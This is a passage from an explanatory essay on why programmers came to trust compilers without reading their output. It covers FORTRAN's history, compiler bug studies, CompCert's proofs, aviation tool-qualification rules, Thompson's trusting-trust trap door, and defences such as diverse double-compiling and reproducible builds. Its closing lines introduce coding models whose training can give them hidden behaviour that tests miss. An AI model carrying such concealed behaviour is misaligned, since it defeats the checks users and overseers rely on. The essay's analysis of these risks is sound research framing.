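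FORTRAN still spread quickly. By the end of 1957, eight months after its release, it accounted for 40 percent of the work on the 704 at Ryckman's laboratories, where it had cut coding effort by a factor of five to ten. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports an April 1958 survey of 26 installations. More than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems, and almost all used it for some. Reports from later in 1958 indicated that it produced more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 computers then equipped to use it. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. Users also told Backus that the compiled programs ran at about the same speed as hand-written ones.

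A few people at every site held out, claiming they could write better code in assembly language, while the majority found FORTRAN simpler and efficient enough, according to an article quoted in the online discussion *Anecdotal Fortran*. At the 1978 conference Aaron Finerman, who had been a sceptical manager, asked Backus why the system had caught on so fast. Backus answered that there were countless reasons but that it was mainly economics (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

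So early users adopted the compiler while it still had bugs. They had good evidence that it saved money and produced fast code, but rather less evidence that its translations were always right. They could reasonably accept that, since the alternative was code that people wrote and copied by hand, which also had errors.

### How reading became less necessary

None of the participants says when most users stopped looking at machine code, so we have to infer the likely reasons from what changed around those users over the next two decades.

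One change was that programs became easier to correct in their source language. The first FORTRAN compiler took about a minute to translate a program containing only the word STOP, and after that it produced about 100 instructions a minute. One early program took 20 minutes to compile, and the compiler spent ten of them planning the use of index registers that the program did not need. Even a small correction meant compiling the entire program again. Such waits gave programmers a reason to patch the machine code by hand, which requires reading it. Backus and Heising accept that slow compiling made it harder to debug in the source language. FORTRAN II, which IBM released in 1958, let programmers divide a program into parts and recompile only the part they had changed.

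Error messages improved as well. The first compiler reported a missing parenthesis as a "non-zero level reduction", which Ryckman says no beginner could understand. Later compilers could also record which instructions came from which line of the source. A tool called a debugger uses this record to stop a running program at a chosen line and show the variables under the names the programmer gave them. With a debugger, programmers can find most of their own mistakes without looking at the instructions.

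Standards also helped. By 1960 other manufacturers had begun to write FORTRAN compilers, and by 1964 the American Standards Association had created a common definition of the language. Without a standard, a user whose program gives different answers on two machines knows that something is wrong, but not which compiler is to blame. A standard specifies what every compiler of the language should do, so a user can often show which one is at fault with a few lines of source and the result they produce.

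Somebody still has to check that compilers follow the standard, and Hopper describes how the US Navy took this on. The Navy always owned at least one of nearly every kind of computer, and it wanted the same program to give the same answers on all of them. Many of its programs were in COBOL, a business language that drew on her earlier work. In the late 1960s the Navy called her back to active duty, and she supervised the development of a set of programs that compared a compiler's behaviour with the COBOL standard. Hopper called it the first attempt to use software to check software. A similar set for FORTRAN came later. Such tests still miss faults, and researchers find bugs even in modern compilers. But one well-equipped group could now do the checking that each installation would otherwise have had to do itself or skip.

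Ordinary use also tested the compiler, because so many programs passed through it. If a fault spoils one program in 10,000, an installation that compiles 500 programs a year has about a 5 percent chance of encountering it within a year. Across 60 such installations, the chance that at least one encounters it is about 95 percent. If that installation's users notice the wrong result and report it, everyone can have the correction.

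### Who still reads machine code

Some people still read machine code, usually because they need to know something the source does not show. Compiler developers read it to check their own work. Engineers who need code to run as fast as possible read the machine code for its busiest loops to see how the compiler translated them, much as FORTRAN's first users did. Programmers who suspect a mistranslation have to read the machine code because the source will seem correct. Security analysts read it because malicious software seldom comes with its source. Cryptographers sometimes write code that should take the same time whatever the secret key is, then check that the compiler has not introduced a shortcut whose timing would reveal the key. In the strictest category of aviation software, developers have to do extra verification on any machine code they cannot trace directly to the source.

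Everyone else could ignore the machine code because they still had the source. In 1958 SHARE, the association of 704 users, made FORTRAN its second official medium for exchanging programs, alongside assembly language. General Motors converted many of its assembly programs to FORTRAN. When a better compiler or a new machine arrived, people could recompile the same source and discard the old translation. They kept some programs for so long that changes to the languages became a nuisance. In 1978 Hopper joked that she would shoot the members of language committees if they kept changing a language without providing a way to convert old programs automatically.

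This record fits better with the view that programmers stopped reading compiler output as they gathered evidence that the compiler worked and found easier ways to deal with their own mistakes. Little in it supports Schluntz's idea that they stopped because their systems had grown too large. The man who ignored 1,000 machine instructions in 1957 had written the 47 statements they came from, and could go back to them when the answer was wrong. Backus later thought IBM's first published plan for FORTRAN, from 1954, hopelessly optimistic about debugging, but even that plan expected people to read the source. It suggested that users check a program "by independently recreating the specifications for a problem from its FORTRAN formulation", which meant working out from the source which problem the program would solve.

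## How reliable are compilers, and when may their output go unchecked?

Compilers still mistranslate some programs. The worst faults are miscompilations, where the compiler gives no warning but produces machine code that does something the source code doesn't allow. LLVM is a set of compiler parts that Clang and the Rust compiler share. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust programs between July 2024 and September 2026. Few Rust programmers inspect the machine code for such errors. Skipping that inspection can still be reasonable if the errors seldom reach working software, or if someone checks the output in another way.

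### Comparing compilers on random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of searching for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums, so they didn't need to know the correct one in advance. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault.

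Comparing compilers this way works only if each test program has exactly one right answer. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. For example, adding two numbers whose total is too large for an "int" is undefined, so the same program could print different totals when built with two correct compilers. Csmith analyses each program while generating it, discards fragments that could break C's rules and puts checks around risky arithmetic.

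The team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the other main open-source C compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their most urgent rating, which can hold up a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a simple comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. Programmers who suspect a compiler often switch off its optimisations, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even then.

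GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding random programs generated by Csmith did not significantly increase the share of the compilers' own code that the tests ran, but those programs exposed bugs that the suites had missed. Tests can run every line of a compiler without trying the combination of features that makes one of those lines fail.

To measure error rates, the researchers ran a million random programs generated by Csmith through ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC. The oldest LLVM mistranslated about one program in 500 and the newest about two in a million, but a version in between got 7.5 percent wrong. LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so the newest version's low error rate may not hold for other kinds of program.

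In all this testing, the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most bugs are in the middle of a compiler, where each compiler represents programs in its own way. By Goldman's argument about second opinions, a second, unrelated compiler that agrees with the first therefore adds real evidence. It would add much less if both compilers used LLVM, since they could share its bugs.

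### How often the bugs reach real software

Fuzzers such as Csmith test compilers on random programs, which may trigger bugs that no sensible programmer would ever encounter. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) measured how much such bugs matter. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers had found 27, a verification tool called Alive had led to eight, and users had run into the other ten while compiling their own programs.

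For each bug, the researchers built 309 Debian Linux packages, more than ten million lines of code in all, with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They recorded whether the compiler reached the faulty code, whether the conditions for the fault seemed to hold, and whether the two versions produced different machine code. If the machine code differed, they ran the package's own tests on both builds.

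| | Found by fuzzers | Found through Alive | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 27 | 8 | 10 |
| Successful package builds | 8,284 | 2,472 | 3,070 |
| Compiler reached the faulty code | 70% | 43% | 65% |
| Fault possibly triggered | 28% | 13% | 19% |
| Machine code differed | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Builds with a test failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Machine code differed in about 5 percent of the 13,826 builds, and the tests revealed a problem in only two. One was in zsh, a program for typing commands. While reading a command, zsh temporarily replaces a colon with a mark that means "end of text", and puts the colon back if it finds an error. The faulty compiler moved the step that puts the colon back, so that it ran even when there was no error. As a result, zsh read past where it should have stopped and rejected a valid command.

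The researchers also tried the SQLite database, whose tests cover more than 98 percent of its statements. One compiler bug made a test fail, but the miscompiled code was in the test program, not in SQLite itself.

A package's tests are only a rough guide to what its users will do, and in a sample of the Debian packages the median test suite ran 47 percent of its package's statements. Marcozzi and colleagues therefore examined some of the altered machine code by hand. Many of the differences did not change what the program did, and the rest would have caused a visible error only in very unusual circumstances.

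Bugs that users had reported did no more damage to other people's programs than bugs found by fuzzers. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that a mature compiler no longer has bugs that affect common code, only bugs triggered by rare combinations of code. If so, years of heavy use provide evidence of a compiler's reliability, as the history of FORTRAN suggested. A new compiler, such as the C compiler that AI agents wrote in 2026, lacks that evidence.

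According to the 2019 study, results could be worse for younger languages such as Rust. Tan and colleagues have since tested 13 Rust programs that run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that lets one party prove to another that a program ran correctly. The proof covers the machine code, so after a miscompilation it would be a valid proof of the wrong calculation. The researchers compiled the programs with and without each of 48 known compiler bugs. Of the 552 pairs they could build, 447 were byte-for-byte identical and nine differed only in layout. The other 96 gave matching answers on every input tried, but there were at most 83 inputs per program. These figures apply only to code that wasn't written to trigger a compiler bug. Someone who knows of such a bug can trigger it deliberately with correct source code.

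Some projects run into compiler bugs in ordinary work. *Understanding Typing-Related Bugs in Solidity Compiler* (2025) summarises research by He and Zhong on 806 changes in 603 GitHub projects. In these changes, programmers worked around bugs in GCC and LLVM by rewriting their own code or restricting which compiler versions people could use. A collection of known cases cannot show how often projects run into such bugs.

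Researchers also keep finding old bugs. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) presents LegoFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to help write test programs. One of the miscompilations it found in GCC came from a change made in 2006 or earlier, so the bug had gone unnoticed through nearly two decades of use. *Archer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that looks for bugs in proposed changes to LLVM before they enter the compiler. It examined 398 changes, and most of the bugs it reported were miscompilations.

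Given these results, a developer of an ordinary web application can sensibly leave the machine code unread. When the program misbehaves, the cause is far more likely to be in the source, and reading the machine code would take time away from finding it. The makers of a pacemaker or a flight-control system have more reason to worry that their code contains one of the rare combinations.

### A proof that covers every program

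Testing can only sample the programs that a compiler may have to translate. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA, comes with a proof that covers all of them. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* calls the proved property semantic preservation, which means that translated code behaves only in ways the source code allows. Leroy and his colleagues wrote the proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software for writing formal proofs. Its small core, the kernel, checks every step.

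Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, put the theorem in words. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour. Marcozzi and colleagues give a simple notation for correct compilation that also fits here. Let P(x) be the set of results that the source program may produce from input x, and T(x) the set that the translated program may produce. The translation is correct for that input if

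T(x) ⊆ P(x),

meaning that every result of the translated program is one the source allows. CompCert's theorem guarantees this for every program it compiles and every input on which that program avoids undefined behaviour.

The two sets need not be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Suppose a program adds the results of two functions, one that prints "a" and one that prints "b". C doesn't specify which to call first, so P(x) contains both "ab" and "ba". A compiled program that always prints "ab" is still a correct translation.

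Undefined behaviour limits the guarantee much more. If a program reads past the end of an array, for instance, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next. Ordinary compilers use the same freedom to produce faster code. Yang and colleagues note that several compilers treat (x + 1) > x as always true for a signed x, even though they also compute the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. Both are allowed because the sum is undefined when x is the largest integer.

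Undefined behavior in C can badly mislead a programmer who reads only the source. Yang and colleagues mention a case that the developers of Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted programs safely, discovered in their code. A routine rewrite had made the code shift a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler then reduced a security check to an instruction that did nothing, though the check was still visible in the source. The compiler had followed the standard, so even a proof that it was correct would not have helped.

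The theorem also covers only successful compilations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The source program serves as the specification for semantic preservation, so if a programmer subtracts where they should have added, CompCert produces machine code that subtracts.

### What the proof leaves out

Yang and colleagues also found miscompilations in CompCert. In one, CompCert treated −1 as greater than the result of a logical "and", which is always 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source and prepares it for translation, and which nobody had proved correct. Two other bugs produced instructions with numbers too large to fit, but the assembler rejected those instructions.

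Researchers testing CompCert with Csmith found none of the bugs in the middle of the compiler that they had found in every other compiler they tested. Partly in response to this testing, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation, after about six years of processor time. That is impressive evidence for the proof, because the researchers were trying to break the compiler.

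Monniaux and Boulmé later examined everything in CompCert's trusted base, which includes:

- Coq itself, in which people have found about one critical bug a year;
- the software that turns the Coq version of the compiler into a program that can run;
- the formal definition of C, which has to match what the C standard means in English;
- the final steps, which expand some instructions and print the assembly code;
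- the assembler and linker, which turn that text into a working program, and any libraries it uses.

They know of no bug in the proved parts of CompCert. Most of the bugs were in the final steps and had rather ordinary causes. CompCert used to print the inputs of a rare multiplication instruction in the wrong order. Its code for copying memory contained a faulty test that could silently lead to wrong machine code on four types of processor. A modified version output one instruction as "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite answer.

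Researchers have worked hard to remove Coq's more exotic assumptions from the trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by those assumptions, and think systematic testing of the printing and expansion code might be more useful. A proof narrows down where the remaining faults can be, so engineers can concentrate their tests there.

CompCert's main drawbacks are that it handles only C and optimises less aggressively than GCC or LLVM. Some industries accept these limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes CompCert's use in control systems for nuclear plants. The engineers avoid any CompCert extension that lacks a proof, and Rocq rechecks the whole proof whenever someone builds the compiler from source.

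### Checking each translation

Gernot Heiser led the design of seL4, an operating system core with its own correctness proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him as saying that he does not rely on CompCert because its proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and the two proofs may assume slightly different meanings for C. He prefers to compile with GCC and then check the result.

Translation validation aims to show that the compiler did the right thing on one particular occasion, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. Their tool, Alive2, compares a function before and after LLVM optimises it. It either proves that the new version is an acceptable replacement or finds inputs for which it is not.

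For example, an optimiser might replace x × 2 ÷ 2 with x. This is correct if x is a signed integer in C, because the two expressions agree unless doubling x gives a number that doesn't fit, and in that case the original is undefined, so the compiler may produce any result. But unsigned integers wrap round to zero when they get too large. If x is an unsigned 32-bit integer equal to 2,147,483,648, doubling it gives 0, and half of that is 0, while the replacement gives 2,147,483,648. A validator should accept the change for signed integers and reject it for unsigned ones, with that value of x as its counterexample.

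Alive2 passes questions like this to an automatic solver. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that the solver can run out of time on complicated formulas. Alive2 also has to check each size of number separately, and it follows loops for only a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss a bug that appears in a later round.

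In their own system, Trivet, conventional software writes the theorem and the routine parts of its proof in Lean, another proof assistant, and a language model writes the difficult parts. Lean's kernel then checks the result. The model may not change the theorem, leave gaps or add assumptions. When a change to the code is wrong, the model proposes a counterexample, which Lean also checks.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 changes of the kind that LLVM makes, half of them correct and half faulty. It proved all 74 correct changes and refuted 73 of the 74 faulty ones. Alive2 is suited to changes that have no loops and use numbers of fixed size, but it could prove only 20 of the 30 correct changes of that kind. Trivet can handle only some kinds of loop. A bad proof from the model wastes time but doesn't lead to a wrong verdict, unless Lean or the formal description of LLVM's language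 has a fault.

CompCert combines both methods. The part that assigns variables to the processor's registers is unproved, so CompCert checks its results. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends validation to the stage where another compiler, LLVM, produces instructions for a common family of ARM processors.

### What aviation requires

Civil aviation has formal rules for deciding which tools' output may go unchecked. Its main software standard is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) gives the American regulator's guidance on using DO-178C, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the closely matching European version. The standard sets objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that developers should produce.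 How much they must do depends on the harm a failure could cause, from Level A, where it could be catastrophic, down to Level D, where it would be minor. (Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety.)

The standard's central rule, as summarised by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, is that developers must qualify a tool if they use it to meet one of the standard's objectives and do not verify its output. Qualifying a tool means assembling evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. Ordinary compilers usually don't need to be qualified, because developers test the finished machine code against the software's requirements. If the code passes, the compiler counts as acceptable for that product.

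The amount of evidence needed depends on what could go wrong. The table rearranges one from *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0* by LDRA, another maker of testing tools. TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
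| Criterion 2: miss an error, when developers also use its result to justify doing less of some other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator whose output nobody checks falls under criterion 1. A tool that measures how much of a program the tests have run falls under criterion 3. An analyser would fall under criterion 2 if developers used it to show that a calculation can never overflow, and then also dropped some of the tests that feed the program abnormal inputs.

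At TQL-1, the tool's makers have to develop it about as rigorously as Level A flight software, with detailed requirements, thorough tests and independent checks. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool does what they need in the setting where they use it, and needs no evidence about how its makers built it. AdaCore, which makes compilers and other programming tools, stresses that a project has to establish the criteria and level before it can apply DO-330.

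The large gap between tools that write code and tools that check it makes sense, because a checker can do harm only by missing an error that is already there. If a generator gets one routine in 100 wrong and a checker misses one error in 100, only one routine in 10,000 is both wrong and approved, assuming their errors are uncorrelated.

Engineers using SCADE KCG, a code generator from the engineering software company Ansys, describe a control system as a diagram in a language that gives every block and connection an exact meaning. KCG then translates the diagram into C. Ansys provides the evidence needed to qualify KCG at TQL-1, the strictest level, and this qualification lets developers skip much of the usual checking of the C code against the diagram. They still have to check that the diagram describes the right behaviour and test the final program.

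An ordinary compiler then translates KCG's C code into machine code. At Level A, the extra verification of untraceable machine code covers instructions that the compiler adds, such as a loop for copying a large block of data or a check that an array index is in range. A common method is to compile samples of every kind of statement the project uses, with the project's compiler settings, and read the resulting machine code. General Motors' engineers did something similar with FORTRAN in 1957, but for fun.

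### What a coding model would have to show

These rules would let a developer use a coding model for aircraft software without qualifying the model, if they verified the code as thoroughly as if a person had written it. At the higher levels, that includes reviewing the source code against detailed requirements. People do this largely by reading, so the model could save typing but would save little of the review work.

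If the developer wanted to skip those checks, the model would fall under criterion 1 and, at Level A, would need TQL-1. Its makers would have to specify what it should produce for every kind of input they allow, then show that its design meets those requirements and that their tests cover them. Ansys can do this for KCG because every diagram has an exact meaning and engineers wrote the rules for translating it. A request in English has no exact meaning, and nobody can yet trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a language model. High benchmark scores would not replace this evidence, because they only show how the model has performed so far.

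Regulators were still developing their approach to machine learning in 2026. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends moving gradually, starting with low-risk uses. This work mainly concerns trained models used in operations, such as one that finds a runway in a camera image. When a model only writes ordinary source code before the aircraft flies, the existing rules on tools still apply.

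Under those rules, a checker would be easier to qualify than the model. In a system like Trivet, the language model doesn't have to be reliable, because nobody accepts its work until Lean has checked it. If a similar system could prove that a model's code met its requirements, the proof checker would need only TQL-5 even at Level A, or TQL-4 if developers also used its results to reduce other work. But Trivet starts with the old code, which serves as an exact specification of what the new code must do. For a new flight-control function, engineers would first have to write that specification themselves.

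## Can a compiler that passes every test still deceive its users?

The bugs that Csmith found were accidents, but people can also plant faults in a compiler on purpose, and much of the usual evidence of reliability doesn't help against those. An accidental bug appears whenever some program happens to trigger it, whereas someone who plants a fault can choose a trigger that no test suite contains. The fault can even persist after its author has removed every trace of it from the compiler's source code.

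Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two US Air Force officers, noticed that a compiler could deceive its users while they were testing the security of Multics, an operating system that many users shared. If an attacker hid a secret entrance, or "trap door", in the system's machine code, its owners could remove it by recompiling the system from source. But Karger and Schell (1974) pointed out in *Multics Security Evaluation* that the attacker could alter the compiler to put the trap door back. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so an altered compiler could also alter each new version of itself. They estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their others, or under $20,000, and thought a foreign agent could easily afford several hundred times more.

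Karger and Schell never built the compiler trap door, but in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) they recall planting a simpler, harmless one in the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then delivered the trap door to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell's 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

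### Thompson's three steps

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, read about the compiler trap door and built one. He explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture.

His first step is a program that prints its own source code. Russ Cox's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) gives an example in one line of Python:

```python
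s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores text with a gap marked %r. The second half prints that text with a quoted copy of itself in the gap, which reproduces the whole line. Thompson points out that such a program can include any amount of extra code and will copy that too.

The second step shows that a compiler can pass on a fact that its source no longer contains. The Unix C compiler was itself a C program. Suppose its developers want to let C programmers write \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v, so the developers first write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler translates \v as 11. They can now replace the 11 in the source with \v, and the new compiler will translate that \v as 11 too. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but every later compiler still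 contains it, because the compiler that built it translated \v as 11.

Thompson's third step uses both tricks to hide something harmful. In outline, the altered compiler works like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add code that accepts a secret password
    if source is the compiler:
        add a copy of both these tests
    translate source into machine code
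```

The second test needs the self-copying trick because the code it adds has to include itself. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and restored the original source. After that, recompiling the clean compiler source produced another altered compiler, and recompiling the clean login program produced one that accepted Thompson's password.

In 2023 Cox asked Thompson for the code, and Thompson said nobody had asked before. The code was 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and its date stamps showed that he had finished it by June 1975. Cox ran it on an emulator of the Unix of that period. The unaltered compiler produced a new compiler of 10,724 bytes from clean source, and the altered one produced 12,918 bytes from the same source. Cox then used the altered compiler to rebuild the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

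Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. A bug in his code made the compiler grow by a byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the mechanism that copied the alteration into each new version. Thompson says they never found out what the alteration was, and that the altered compiler never left Bell Labs.

### What reading the source leaves open

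Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and that they can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. His demonstration supports a narrower claim, that someone could read every line of source code for a program and its compiler and still not know what the program's machine code does. This is because the machine code depends on both the program's source and the compiler that translated it, and that compiler's machine code depends in turn on its own source and an earlier compiler. The demonstration doesn't show that hidden code is likely, or that no other check could find it.

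A proof about a compiler's source has the same gap. For example, the software that turns CompCert from Coq into a runnable program could add hidden code. Reading the machine code would avoid the problem in principle, but modern compilers are far too large for that, and people need a program to display the machine code. According to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2005 paper by the security researcher David A. Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration also altered the Unix program that displayed machine code.

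Planted faults also undermine the evidence from ordinary use. Users report accidental bugs because they see wrong results, but a well-hidden planted fault shows its victims nothing wrong. Thompson's code changed the login program only when it found one particular line, which random test programs would almost never contain. It also did nothing when a user asked the compiler to print an intermediate version of the program, where the change would have been visible. Wheeler adds that if planted code does malfunction, programmers may mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

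Attackers have used altered programming tools against real targets. In 2015, developers downloaded tainted copies of Xcode, Apple's software for making iPhone apps, and these copies put malicious code into the apps they built. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports an estimate by the security company FireEye that this attack, XcodeGhost, affected more than 4,000 apps. Reviewing an app's source would not have revealed the attack. It was simpler than Thompson's, since the attackers only had to get developers to install a tainted copy.

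Cox thinks most attackers do not need Thompson's method, because programmers routinely download and run strangers' code that almost nobody has checked. Most organisations therefore have good reason to deal with easier attacks first. His argument is less reassuring for anyone whose opponent can spend years attacking a compiler that thousands of other programs depend on.

### Compiling the compiler twice

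Wheeler accepts that people must rely on others, as they do for food and shelter. He thinks Thompson's attack was a problem because nobody had a practical way to check independently that machine code matched its source. Henry Spencer suggested one in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a method he calls diverse double-compiling.

The 2005 paper sets out the simplest case, a compiler that compiles its own source. Let A be the machine code of the suspect compiler and s the source code that supposedly produced it. Let T be a second, unrelated compiler, and let c(s, X) stand for the machine code that results when compiler X compiles s. The check then goes as follows:

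1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A, so that c(s, A) = A. An altered compiler like Thompson's can pass this step too, but a failure means that something about the process is not yet under control.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B, so that B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, then

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

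B will not look like A, because T generates different instructions. For example, one compiler may add two numbers with "add" and another with "lea". But if s is the source of A, then A and B are two translations of the same program and should behave identically. That program is a compiler, so A and B should produce the same output when they compile s. The first step established that A's output is A, so B's output should also be A.

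If A contains hidden code, it can't insert that code into the new compiler, because nobody runs A in steps 2 and 3. The compared files therefore differ. For Thompson's compiler, the test would have compared a clean file of 10,724 bytes with an altered one of 12,918.

The method depends on several assumptions. T has to implement the language as s requires, including any nonstandard features. The options, libraries and other inputs that affect the result have to match those used to make A. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. T can be nondeterministic as long as every version of B it might produce behaves correctly.

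The most important assumption is that T, and the computers that run the test, do not contain hidden code that would affect the result in the same way as the hidden code in A. As Cox puts it, a match means the two compilers are either both clean or both altered in the same way. Wheeler argues that defenders can make the second possibility very unlikely. They choose T themselves, perhaps long after the attack, and can keep their choice secret, use a compiler older than A or write a new one. T can be slow, and it only has to compile one program. Defenders can also repeat the test with other compilers, and an attacker would have to have altered them all.

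Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), extends the method to compilers that were built by a different compiler, and proves that it works if its assumptions hold. His tests show how much care the comparison takes. In tcc, a small C compiler, a number took up 12 bytes but used only ten, and the other two varied between builds. When Wheeler tried GCC, with Intel's compiler as T, the results differed at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, copied part of its own library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding everything, so the finished program mixed code from two compilers. Once he corrected this, the files matched exactly.

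Wheeler also tested a Lisp compiler that another researcher had altered in the way Thompson described. The altered compiler could reproduce itself and translated a simple sample program correctly, but it failed Wheeler's comparison. The bytes that differed included code to detect a login program, which an ordinary compiler does not need.

A match shows only that a compiler's machine code corresponds to its source, not that the compiler is harmless. If the source contains a trap door, both versions will too, and someone has to find it by other means. Wheeler still considers this a large improvement, because developers are used to reviewing source. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) includes translation validation, the approach behind Alive2, among methods broader than Wheeler's. But translation validation requires a definition of what both versions mean, while Wheeler's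 final comparison only requires checking whether two files are identical.

### Identical builds and tiny beginnings

Wheeler's test is possible only if people can repeat a build and get the same bytes. Often they can't, because compilers and build tools put details like the time, the folder or the user's name in their output. Wheeler had to build his own copy of GCC for his experiment because the makers of his Linux system had not recorded enough information to recreate theirs.

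A reproducible build gives identical machine code whenever someone repeats it from the same source in the same build environment. Anyone can then rebuild a published program and compare the two copies. If an attacker has tampered with the publisher's build machine, the copies will differ. In 2023 Cox wrote that almost nobody made this comparison, even for open-source systems. By February 2026 a public service was monitoring Debian's official packages and trying to rebuild them, according to the Reproducible Builds project's report for that month.

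Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, went further in May. In *bits from the release team* (2026), it announced that it "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now blocks new packages from entering the next release if nobody can reproduce them, as well as updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 percent of rebuilds succeeded on each type of processor. Paul Gevers of the release team acknowledged in a follow-up message (2026) that there will be exceptions, though he hopes their number will fall.

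Reproducible builds catch tampering at one site but not a fault in a tool that all the sites share, because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same altered compiler gets the same altered result. To guard against a shared fault, people can use Wheeler's method or bootstrap their compilers, building them up from a program small enough to check by hand.

*Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) describes how someone could build a C compiler starting from a tiny program written directly in machine code. This first program turns pairs of typed characters into bytes. Given the text "8d 04 37 c3", for example, it would write the four bytes Clang generates for a function that adds two numbers. People can use it to make a slightly more capable program, use that to make another, and eventually reach a full C compiler. They have to read the source at each stage, but the first program is the only machine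 code they have to check by hand.

Guix, a free operating system, has gone furthest with this idea. Its chain of programs starts from a seed of 357 bytes, which is 714 characters when typed out, or well under a page. In a mailing-list discussion of Cox's article, someone objected that fetching the seed and its sources would involve megabytes of other software. Jeremiah Orians (2023) replied that it was "available in printed form if you would like". The objection still holds in part, because the seed has to run on a processor nobody has built by hand, and Guix uses some existing software to manage the process. Thompson had warned that faults get harder to detect at lower levels, down to the hardware.

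Bootstrapping has spread much less than reproducible builds. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News wrote in November 2025 that very few operating systems had adopted it, although several projects had made it possible. Wheeler's page lists work from January 2026 by Laurent Huberdeau, who built a reproducible set of C tools starting from the standard Unix command language. Many separately written programs can run this language, so people need not rely on any one of them.

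The methods also support one another. Developers have used double-compiling to check the compiler in GNU Mes, an early link in the Guix chain. They rebuilt it on three Linux systems with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common. When Orians argued for bootstrapping over double-compiling, Wheeler (2023) answered that there was no need to choose, "as each aids the others".

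### Two models, two different programs

Like the compiler in Thompson's second step, a coding model gets its behaviour from its history, and nobody has written that behaviour down in a form people can read. Researchers have found that training can give models behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal.

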